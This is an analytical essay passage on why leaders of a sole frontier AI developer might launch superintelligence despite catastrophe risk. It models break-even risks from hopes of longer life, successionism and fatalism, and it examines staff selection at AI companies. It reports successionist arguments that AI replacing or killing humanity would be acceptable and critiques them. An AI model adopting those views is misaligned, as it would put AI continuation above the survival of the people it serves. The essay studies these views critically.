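A leader hoping for 1,400 years has a break-even risk of 97% if the only alternative is never to launch, but the same hope can make them careful if they have time to wait. A 40-year-old with this hope who expects safety to improve has a great deal to lose from a failed launch and will probably still be alive in ten years. In the slower of the two cases, he waits until the risk is below 6%, which is stricter than the 9.1% the base-case leader would accept in a single decision. A competitor would cut this wait short, so such patience is an advantage of having no rivals.

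The leader's patience depends on safety improving. If the risk stays at 20% whatever anyone does, waiting only makes the leader older, so they launch immediately. They also launch immediately if they wrongly believe that further safety work is useless, or that there is hardly any risk left to remove. A 60-year-old who believes a 20% risk is only 5%, and expects to remove a tenth of it in a year, would gain half a percentage point by waiting that year but lose 1.2 points.

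Impatience can have the same effect as age. Suppose a leader expects life after the launch to be wonderful from the first day, and cares about it 3% less for each year of delay. The calculation adds that 3% to their yearly chance of dying. A 40-year-old man with this attitude is in as much of a hurry as a perfectly patient man of 74. But Bostrom found that if the launch only adds years at the end of life, impatient people care less about those years and wait longer.

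In Bostrom's own models, short delays are mostly best. He expects safety work to go fastest after a developer has built AGI but before it deploys the system widely, because researchers can then study the actual system and use its help. In his scenarios, progress is very rapid in the first weeks or months of such a pause, fast for the next year or so, and slower after that. The best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to slow down before deploying it. In some scenarios, it is even worth speeding up AGI development to reach the pause sooner.

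He also models a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is and keeps testing it. The best policy then has no fixed launch date. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and holds back if it keeps failing. This policy helps only if the people in charge let the results change their minds.

These models overstate how much most people would lose by delay, because Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That produces the right remaining life expectancy, forty years, but puts too many of the deaths early. An American man does not face a 2.5% risk until he is about 70, and the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom mentions work out at less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. With a 20% starting risk of catastrophe that shrinks by a tenth each year, the formula for his basic timing model gives a wait of eight months, whereas the wait for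 the 40-year-old in the table is 12 years.

Bostrom also worries about the opposite mistake, waiting too long. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each generation of them may prefer to wait a few more decades, so the launch may never come, and other people would go on dying. He thinks rivalry would normally prevent this and that the danger is greatest with a single dominant developer or an international body.

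### Objections to the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacked Bostrom's paper for leaving out consent, an omission he called shockingly elitist. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

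One reader made the point about who bears the gamble more sharply. Suppose someone could give 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, yet in the simplest model it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. The gamble is arguably worse, since killing 97% leaves survivors who can have children.

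Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that reading it as a guide to acceptable risk would be misleading. He added that actively killing people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that a lottery with a few winners would leave people with very unequal lives. The paper includes a warning that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström found such disclaimers unsatisfactory. He argued that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave consideration of future generations for later work, and he feared that policymakers would take the analysis literally.

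Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever is decided. Several readers objected that people alive today care about their children's happiness and humanity's survival as well as their own lifespans. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it is worth working out what each part of a complicated ethics implies. He thinks governments act on an even narrower view, because they give little weight to foreigners who are already alive. He also argues in the paper that old people who would delay AI for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance young people who would hurry it for their grandparents'.

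Another reader adjusted the basic timing model and suggested that a little concern for future people changes the best time to launch considerably. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, launching after nine years gives the longest life expectancy, about 774 years, but the risk is still 32%. If people would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of everyone who might live later, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%. This fairly small sacrifice halves the risk because life expectancy changes slowly around its peak.

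Others pointed out that losing control of AI might lead to something worse than death, which would make D negative. The large possible gain limits how much this lowers the break-even risk. If a leader thought catastrophe was as bad as forty years of life are good, D would be −40 and the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 94%.

The strongest objection to the 97% figure is that superintelligence may not be the only route to a longer life. If ordinary medicine might defeat ageing, stopping is worth more than forty years, so S rises. For a leader who thinks they have a 10% chance of reaching 1,400 years through medicine, S is 176 and the break-even risk is 87%. At a 50% chance, S is 720 and the break-even risk is 49%. If they were certain of reaching 1,400 years this way, S would equal G and no risk would be worth taking.

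Bostrom accepts this logic. He writes that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. He tests this as a variation on his main results and never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. His critics found this strange because the paper examines the speed of safety research in detail. He replied that medical progress against ageing had been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That would give a sole developer the attractive third option of using its existing AI to work on ageing and delaying the launch of superintelligence.

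### What leaders say about living longer

The heads of AI companies talk about curing disease more readily than about living for centuries. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who also runs a drug-discovery company, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within about a decade. That would be a great benefit, but it would not be radical life extension, because someone cured of cancer at 85 still has an 85-year-old body.

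Dario Amodei of Anthropic goes further in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes AI compressing as much as a century of biological progress into about a decade and suggests that this could double the human lifespan to 150. Amodei is in his early forties. An American man of 43 can expect to live 35 more years. Living to 150 would give him 107, making his break-even risk 67%, well above the 25% chance of disaster that Amodei has quoted. Even if a leader of his age saw only a one-in-six chance of reaching 150, and otherwise expected no gain, his break-even risk would be about 25%.

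Hope of a longer life may not be why Amodei goes ahead. He presents longer life as a benefit for everyone, and he has not said that he would accept a high risk of extinction to get it. But he has a personal reason to dislike delay. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that his father had died in 2006 of an illness that became mostly curable a few years later. Häggström thinks Amodei shares Bostrom's haste. He suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, and he doesn't mention a wish to live longer.

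*MIT Technology Review* reported in 2023 that Sam Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a start-up that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. The investment is better evidence of his hopes than a remark in an interview. It suggests that he values extra years highly, which raises G, but also that he thinks a biotechnology company might provide some of them without superintelligence, which raises S and makes stopping more attractive. If a base-case leader expected ten extra years whether or not the AI project went ahead, S would be 50 and G would be 54, and the break-even risk would fall from 9.1% to 7.4%.

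Elon Musk argued against very long lives in 2022, saying that people rarely change their minds, so a society in which nobody died would stagnate. The leaders of frontier companies evidently don't all want people to live much longer.

Political leaders would matter more if a state ran the only project. On 3 September 2025, a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about lifespan as they walked to a military parade. According to the Associated Press account carried by Newsday (2025), Xi said through a translator that people used to say it was rare to reach 70 and now say that you are still a child at that age. Putin's interpreter then said that people would keep receiving transplanted organs, become younger and "perhaps even achieve immortality". A voice that sounded like Xi's began a sentence about what some people predict for this century, and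 after a gap in the sound someone mentioned living to 150. The Associated Press could not tell whether Xi made the remark about 150, but The Irish Times' *Hot mic catches Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, attributes the prediction to him.

Putin confirmed the conversation at a press conference later that day, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025) describes his interest in the subject as growing. Xi, unlike Putin, governs a country at the frontier of AI. But small talk before a parade reveals little about what he would risk, and the recorded remarks were about biotechnology and didn't mention AI. Longevity scientists interviewed by Pattillo (2025) for *National Geographic* doubted that replacing organs could make anyone live for ever. A leader who believed it could would have less reason to gamble on superintelligence,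 because he would expect to live longer without it.

The ages of these men may matter more than their conversation. Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg are in their early forties, Hassabis is 50 and Musk is 55. Xi is 73, and the American president, Donald Trump, is 80. If the risk of catastrophe were 20%, an average American man of Altman's age who hoped to live for centuries would wait as long as each year of delay cut the risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points. At Xi's age the figure is 2.5 points, and at Trump's it is almost 5. Putting frontier AI under government control could therefore give the decision to people who have much less time to wait. But old leaders often care about their children, their country or their reputation after death, and any of these could outweigh their interest in a longer life.

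### What the public wants

Most Americans say they want only a modestly longer life. In September 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 8,750 adults what age they would want to live to if they had the choice. The average answer was 91, which is 13 years above life expectancy at birth (Pew Research Center, *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91*, 2025). The average was 93 for men and 88 for women. In the detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2025), 6% chose an age between 101 and 120 and 5% chose 121 or more, though the form accepted answers up to 200.

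Attitudes to living much longer seem to have changed little in twelve years. In an earlier Pew survey, reported by BenefitsPRO (2013), 56% of Americans said they would not want a treatment that let them live to 120. The median ideal lifespan was 90 in 2013, and the median preferred age in 2025 was also 90.

These answers probably understate how much people would like the future that Bostrom describes. The 2025 question did not promise good health, and many people picture extreme old age as years of illness and loneliness. Bostrom thinks this image of old age explains why people commonly feel that about seventy years make a full life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If people value life this much when they are old and ill, they might want far more of it if they could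 be young again.

Taken at face value, though, the surveys suggest that a leader who hopes to live for centuries wants something most of the public does not. Consider a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78, would like to reach 90, and sees no value in the years after that. For this person G is 52, and the break-even risk is 23%. A leader of the same age who wants 1,400 years has a break-even risk of 97%. Both would accept a 20% risk, but only the leader would accept 50%, even if they agreed on every fact about AI and would receive the same treatment. In practice the public might refuse much smaller risks, as Häggström expects. Neither Pew question covered what chance of death people would accept for the extra years.

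## Accepting that AI may replace humanity

Successionists would accept or welcome AI replacing humanity, so they may not see human extinction as a catastrophe if AI survives. A leader who agrees with them might still go ahead with developing AI despite knowing the true odds of catastrophe, expecting to die with everyone else and having no hope of a longer life.

The belief leaves the odds alone and raises D, the value of catastrophe. Suppose the base-case leader thinks a world of AIs, with no people left in it, would be three-quarters as good as living out their own forty years. D is then 30, and the break-even risk is

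B = (44 − 40) / (44 − 30) = 4/14 = 28.6%

compared with 9.1% for someone who sees no value in such a world. At a D of 40 the leader accepts any risk short of certainty, and above 40 they go ahead even if they are certain that everyone will die.

Successionists disagree about which AI should replace humanity. Some would welcome any AI more intelligent than people. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which lists reasons for not worrying about AI, calls this position "let the smarter beings win". For someone who holds it, D is high whatever kind of AI takes over.

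Others would accept being replaced only by what Dan Faggella, an American AI market researcher, calls a "worthy successor", a being with more intelligence, ability and moral value than all of humanity. He thinks it would have to be conscious. For these people, D depends on what the AI turns out to be like. Still others say only that replacement is inevitable and resisting it is pointless. They need not think it would be good, so their belief affects the calculation differently.

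Many successionists also imagine a gentle process. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. A leader might be happy for people to dwindle over centuries while AI takes over, but horrified by an AI that killed everyone next year. That leader's D for a total catastrophe would be close to 0.

### When only a worthy successor will do

Suppose a leader values the world of a worthy successor at 40 and that of an unworthy one at 0. Then D is 40 times the chance that an AI that kills everyone is worthy.

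| Chance that the AI is worthy | D | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 11.8% |
| 50% | 20 | 16.7% |
| 75% | 30 | 28.6% |
| 90% | 36 | 50% |

To accept a 20% risk, the leader has to put that chance above 60%. This is a lot of confidence to have in a system that would have escaped its makers' control and killed eight billion people. The estimate is partly a factual judgement, so evidence could change it. A leader who learned that the project's AI was probably not conscious would have a lower D and might stop.

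These figures leave out the chance of creating a worthy successor later. If the leader stops, or if the project succeeds and people stay in charge, humanity can still build one when it understands more about minds. Suppose the leader values a worthy successor's world at 100, and thinks a catastrophe now has a 40% chance of producing one and a patient humanity has a 60% chance of eventually producing one. D is then 40, but S rises from 40 to 100 and G from 44 to 104. The break-even risk is 4/64, or 6.3%, which is lower than in the base case. If the leader ignored the later chance, D and S would both be 40, and the leader would accept any risk.

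*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes a similar argument on a cosmic scale. If AI is going to settle the universe, slowing down would lose it a few galaxies a year at worst, whereas rushing could waste the whole future. Suppose, using made-up round numbers, that AI could reach five billion galaxies and loses five for each year of delay. Waiting a century would then lose one ten-millionth of the total. Anyone who cares about a worthy successor should accept that delay if it reduces the chance of an unworthy one by more than one ten-millionth.

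People who want a worthy successor therefore have a strong reason to fear an unworthy one, and to prefer careful projects to hasty ones. Faggella seems to recognise this, since the outline of his January 2026 conversation with the writer Robert Wright (2026) includes a part on succession scenarios to avoid.

### From mind children to effective accelerationism

The best-known image of this idea comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) treats intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. In a later passage, quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Moravec explained that he was less alarmed than many people because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". He expected tame machines to give people a comfortable retirement before humanity faded away. A leader who shared this view would expect to live out their life in comfort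 and lose nothing personally. But Moravec was describing a handover that goes well, and approving of that is no reason to accept a sudden takeover.

Like Moravec, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings. In 2015 there was also an attempt to found Way of the Future, a religion that would worship a godhead based on AI.

The most eminent advocate of this view today is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in 2025. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument: no government or organisation can impose one view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton concludes that AI, or people augmented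 by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now.

The first step matters most for a sole developer. If a project had no close rival, it could hold back for a long time, and the argument would then show only that succession will come eventually. The essay Keep the Future Human rejects the whole argument, calling the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate".

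The four steps don't show that succession is good, so Sutton argues for that separately. He takes what he calls the point of view of the universe, and describes designed beings as its latest great stage, after stars, planets and life. In *The future of AI* (Sutton 2026), which summarizes a February talk, he says people should embrace the change with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He told Patel that he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

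For a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length, David Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that it would be OK if people were truly holding the universe back from being the best it could be. But he also told Patel that any change should be voluntary, and called this very important. An extermination would not be voluntary, so it is hard to say what D Sutton would assign to one.

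Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a more aggressive movement. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded it in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from a theory in physics that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy. They treat life, evolution, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing this. They argue that the universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should follow its "will" by speeding up the process. Since most of the available energy lies beyond Earth, they think intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach it, and they write that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

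Even if the physics is right, it only describes what tends to happen, not what should happen. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the ecosystem.

Both Sutton and Verdon oppose putting AI under central control. Sutton's 2026 talk calls for decentralised cooperation, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that top-down control is bound to fail because no authority can understand a system as complicated as civilisation. They would presumably dislike having a sole developer, and seem unlikely to be asked to run one. However, someone who shares their view of succession but not their opposition to central control could still end up in charge.

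### What Page told Musk

The most famous argument about successionism took place in 2015 between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. Musk testified about it in a California court in April 2026. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone unfairly biased towards their own species. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of this insult.

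Musk was under oath, but he had a stake in the case. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, explains that he was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for more than $150 billion, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. It helped his case to say that he had co-founded OpenAI for humanity's sake. OpenAI's lawyers said he had simply lost a power struggle. Musk also testified that Page stopped speaking to him after he recruited Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI, so the two men were no longer friends. Page does not seem to have given his own account in public.

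The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, gave an earlier account in *Life 3.0* (2017). He wrote that Page had made a passionate case for digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that Page thought the outcome was "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds be free.

This supports Musk's claim that Page favoured digital minds, but suggests a different attitude to the risk. Musk describes Page as someone who recognises that everyone might die and doesn't object, which means a high D, whereas Tegmark describes him as expecting things to turn out well, which means a low perceived risk. If Tegmark's description is right, test results showing that an AI was dangerous might make Page reconsider, but they would not trouble him if Musk's is right.

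Page stopped running Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2019. He and his co-founder Sergey Brin still hold about half of its votes, so he may have more formal power over a frontier developer than anyone else reported to be sympathetic to AI replacing humanity. But no public evidence shows that these views have affected Google's decisions about AI safety, and a remark from 2015 may not describe what he thinks now.

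### Arguments for a successor

The main argument for succession starts from the idea that a being's experiences matter regardless of what it is made of. On this view, if a computer could be happy, its happiness would count as much as a person's. Computers might also support far more minds in far more places. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asks why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it further.

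This argument fails if the AI has no experiences, because a universe full of machines that felt nothing would be worthless by the successionists' own standard. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether an AI is conscious. The cosmologist Martin Rees's support depends on whether it is, as the title of his interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, indicates.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* dismisses the worry, arguing that "zombie" intelligences would lose out in evolution to conscious ones. But it only assumes that consciousness emerges once intelligence is large and complex enough. Today's AI can already prove famous theorems, and nobody has shown that it feels anything when it does, which suggests that a system might be intelligent without experiencing anything. Evolution also doesn't reliably produce good results. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*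 points out that it favors whatever spreads, including selfishness, and that this would be bad for the AIs as well as for people.

Successionists also argue that loyalty to humanity is a prejudice like racism. They say that denying the future to a mind because it runs on silicon is no better than denying people rights because of their skin colour. *AI Risk Skepticism* describes a related objection, that imposing human values on our "mind children" would be a kind of forced assimilation.

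Even if a conscious AI matters as much as a person, that would not justify replacing people with AIs. Killing eight billion people to make room for AIs would then be as bad as killing eight billion AIs to make room for people. A successionist also needs to believe that it is right to replace existing beings with better ones. Few people accept this principle when it is applied to humans. For example, a couple are not entitled to their neighbours' house just because they would have happier children than the neighbours.

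Sigal Samuel puts the objection differently in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She argues that value is always value to someone, not value from a cosmic vantage point, and that people are valuable to themselves. A successionist could reply that conscious AIs would be someone too. On a person-affecting view, though, AIs that may never exist have no claim to be created, so their happiness cannot make up for the deaths of living people. Bostrom takes that view when he argues for accepting a high risk in the hope of a much longer life. A leader who relied on both his argument and the successionist one would have to switch ethical theories between them.

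The evolutionary argument for accepting replacement is that every species came from an earlier one. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that people would never have existed if our ancestors had been frightened of being surpassed. *Why I am not a successionist* replies that this confuses having descendants with being replaced. Chimp-like apes continued their line by evolving into humans. They would have been replaced if they had farmed llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and good, peacefully sterilised the apes and taken over the planet. The essay favours a future with our actual descendants, even if it came more slowly and contained less total good.

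Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, also objects that most people would not consent to succession. They want their children to inherit the future, so a developer could bring succession about only by force or trickery. He thinks it is far too early to decide, because people could become much wiser, individually and together, and might then choose some kind of handover after thinking it through. He accuses successionists of arguing only that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that whichever form arrives first will be good.

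Some people who want AI to have a great deal of power also want to wait. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, but only to ones that are aligned, coherent and well tested. A sole developer whose leaders held this milder view would have strong reason to spend years on testing.

### How many people believe it

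Nobody seems to have done a large survey asking AI researchers whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, so estimates of how many think so rest on conversations. Price called successionism a niche position with influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price in an interview that he had often heard such ideas when AI researchers met over dinner, and that some of them thought having children made people too attached to the human species. He said that few people believed this, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

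In 2023, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction risk had argued that human extinction from AI was morally okay, and that about another 5% had argued it would be good. These rough figures are from memory and cover only people willing to discuss extinction with him. *Why I am not a successionist* also reports an impression that a large fraction of people in AI safety would accept replacement by a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI.

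In September 2025, Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium that Faggella had organised in New York. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. One researcher from a major AI company told her it was okay if humans did not survive at all. He said the human spirit would live on in AIs because they had learned from human writing. Samuel concluded that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential.

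A guest list is weak evidence for this. Samuel attended, as did Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella thanked Carson for his courage and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. If Faggella was right, the view is rare elsewhere. Some attendees preferred to merge people with machines, and not all of them called themselves successionists.

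The guests on Faggella's interview series hold equally varied views. Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”* features the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who, as the title suggests, sees the successor as a better civilisation that uses AI.

Support for e/acc is also a poor guide to what someone thinks about extinction. Vox mentions that the investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" in a manifesto, but he also wrote there that people will always be the masters of technology, which is the opposite of succession. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman once told Verdon online that "you cannot outaccelerate me", but he was boasting about speed, so the remark isn't evidence of his D.

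Altman's clearest statement on replacement is a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, in which he guessed that people would either create digital intelligence and then fade away as a species, or find a way to merge with it. He thought merging was probably the best case. No current head of a frontier AI company appears to have said publicly that human extinction would be acceptable.

The people known to hold this view mostly lack the authority to act on it. Sutton is a professor, Verdon runs a company that designs computers, and Faggella organises events. The cheerful researcher Samuel met may influence experiments, but he does not decide whether his company builds superintelligence. Staff beliefs could still affect what leaders hear about risk, since staff will have a mix of motives.

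The public appears to be strongly opposed to AI replacing humanity, although surveys have mostly asked about related questions. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that 69% of American adults supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In the same survey, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI if it existed, so some people evidently sympathise with digital minds but would still rather nobody built them. A leader with a high D would be taking a risk on behalf of people who mostly see no benefit in it.

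### Successionism as relief from distress

Kulveit focuses on why successionism might spread more than on whether it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, he writes, and almost everyone wants to see themselves as good, so it is painful for them to believe that their work may kill everyone. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad, and nobody wants to end up on the wrong side of history. Successionism has a good chance of catching on because it removes all this discomfort at once, by letting people who build dangerous AI believe they are playing a heroic part in the history of the universe.

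He expects the pressure to be strongest in people closest to the work. If he is right, leaders will be more drawn to successionism than the public, and more so as they come to see AI as more dangerous. That would undermine a natural safeguard, which is that evidence of danger ought to make a leader stop. If the evidence also pushed D above 24, a base-case leader would accept a 20% risk they had previously refused.

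A leader can also relieve the same discomfort by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. Kulveit thinks both beliefs are more common than successionism, and they fit better with what the heads of AI companies say. A sole developer would find the second belief much harder to use.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He thought someone could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, has suggested that believing in AI catastrophe appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have secret, important knowledge. Another reader pointed out that people can also reach a view by reasoning about consciousness and ethics, and that explaining beliefs by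 the comfort they bring could discredit almost any belief.

Kulveit replied that successionism is an unusual case because hardly any philosophers endorse the forms he describes, and those who examine the arguments find clear mistakes. This would help show the view is false, but people can believe false things for many reasons besides distress.

The idea's history counts somewhat against Kulveit's explanation. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when AI researchers had no reason to fear that their work was about to end the world. The idea therefore did not begin as relief from that fear, though it may be spreading for that reason now. Researchers could test this by asking staff at AI companies about both risk and replacement when they join and again a few years later. If Kulveit is right, those who become more worried and stay should also become more accepting of replacement. Without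 such a study, his explanation remains a plausible guess.

### Resignation

Musk has come closer to accepting a bad outcome than his argument with Page suggests. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

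Musk's remark is not successionism, because he did not say that a world without people would be good. At the trial nine months later, he was still presenting himself as humanity's defender against Page. The remark also changes the calculation little if taken literally. If seeing the arrival of superintelligence, even a fatal one, were worth as much to a leader as a year of life, D would rise from 0 to 1 and the break-even risk would rise from 9.1% to 9.3%. Musk had put the chance of annihilation at 20% earlier that year, so curiosity alone would not make a base-case leader with his estimate go ahead.

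Believing that disaster is inevitable has less effect than one might expect, because a leader who applies the belief consistently has both less to lose and less to gain by going ahead. Suppose a leader is convinced that AI will replace humanity in 20 years whatever anyone does. Stopping is then worth 20 years instead of 40, but success would also improve only those 20 years. If it made each of them a tenth better, G would be 22 and the break-even risk would be 2/22, which is still 9.1%.

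Fatalism makes leaders reckless when they apply it only to what happens if they stop. If they think that humanity has 20 years left unless their own project succeeds, S is 20 while G stays at 44, and the break-even risk rises to 55%. Companies can defend that belief while they have rivals. Musk makes a version of it plausible by comparing AI to a very smart child. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his testimony that parents cannot control such a child once it grows up, but can teach it good values first. Someone who thinks that such an AI is coming anyway will want to be the one who shapes its values. The leaders of a sole developer could not say that it was coming anyway, because they would be deciding whether to build it at all.

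## From one leader's beliefs to a project's decision

Beliefs that are each too weak to change a decision can change it together. A base-case leader who mistakes a 20% risk for a 10% one still stops, because the break-even risk is 9.1%. A leader who judges the risk correctly but believes they would have a 50% chance of surviving another 20 years in a shelter also stops, because that belief raises the break-even risk only to 11.8%. A leader who holds both beliefs goes ahead, because 10% is below 11.8%.

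When three beliefs shift together, smaller shifts are enough to change the decision. Suppose a leader puts the risk at 15%, has the same hope of surviving, and expects success to add six years instead of four. The break-even risk is then 6/36, or 16.7%, which is above the leader's estimate, so the leader goes ahead. If any one of the three beliefs were missing, the leader would stop. An adviser who tested each belief separately against the base case would see no change in the decision and conclude that none of them mattered.

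Leaders also depend on other people, who tell them how dangerous a system is and may have a vote on whether to launch it. Those people have their own beliefs, and they are on the project because they chose to join it or were chosen for it.

### Who joins and who leaves

An organisation can come to underestimate a risk without anybody in it changing their mind. Suppose qualified researchers fall into four equal groups, which put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%. Their average is 20%, which is right. If the most worried group refuses to join, the average among the rest is about 12%. If the people who say 20% later resign, it drops to 7.5%, and the remaining staff would on average advise a base-case leader to go ahead.

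Economic theory predicts some sorting of this kind. Van den Steen (2005), in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, showed that a manager with strong beliefs about the right course of action will attract employees who agree. *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, also by Van den Steen, gives a reason: people want colleagues who share their assumptions because they expect such colleagues to make the right decisions. A company founded by a pessimist would fill with pessimists by the same process.

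The journalist Jasmine Sun has asked researchers at frontier AI companies why they do the work. In June 2026 she described these hour-long, off-the-record conversations to Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Sun said it was not uncommon for researchers to put the chance of AI killing everybody at something like 10%. She thought the most common answer was that AI would be worth the risk if it went well, because it would end disease, make people immortal and make everything cheap. Others believed that somebody would build superintelligence anyway and that they could make it a little safer by taking part. Some also wanted shares in an AI company before AI made their labour worthless.

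A few prominent people told Sun that they did not mind whether humans stayed in charge, or that they would prefer humans not to. One worried that "the monkeys" would still be in charge. Sun stressed that this was not the majority view in the companies. She gave no counts and did not choose her interviewees at random, so her account is better evidence of which motives exist than of how common they are.

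Removing rivals through a merger would undermine only one of these motives, the belief that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway. The hope of a wonderful future would remain. The wish for a financial stake would still motivate people only if the merged project offered shares, which a government project might not.

Sun also argued that so few people can build frontier AI that one person's unusual beliefs can decide very large questions. In its early days, DeepMind was running out of money because investors would not back scientists who had no business plan. According to Sun, the company survived because one investor, Luke Nosek, believed that AGI was possible.

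Some worried staff do leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to build advanced AI before their rivals, who they believed would be less responsible. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) notes that prominent people had already left both companies over safety.

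But many worried people stay. After Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote that among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, promotion does not favour optimists. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down the automation of AI development. In the week Coxon left, Axios described a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast to go. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs absurd. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote that humanity could lose control of AI if people did not act. These statements are hard to reconcile with Coxon's description of OpenAI, at least as it applies to senior staff.

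Companies may deliberately recruit worried people. Sun pointed out that many of the best researchers care about safety, so an executive who doesn't care has a reason to pretend. She also found that start-up investors use "doomer" as an insult for people who want to slow AI down, which may put some young people off safety work. The word carries less stigma inside the AI companies.

Selection seems to favour confidence in one's own company. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning that year, describes this in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh thinks the company selects for altruistic people who want to reduce the danger. People who believe their company is better than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. By this account, Anthropic began by wondering whether it should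 do research on more capable AI at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable.

Even if only one developer existed, its staff could believe they were the safest people to build AI, and that belief could shape how they respond to outside inspectors or a proposed pause. Nobody publishes figures comparing the worries of people who leave AI companies with those of people who stay, so we can't tell whether turnover makes their staff more optimistic overall.

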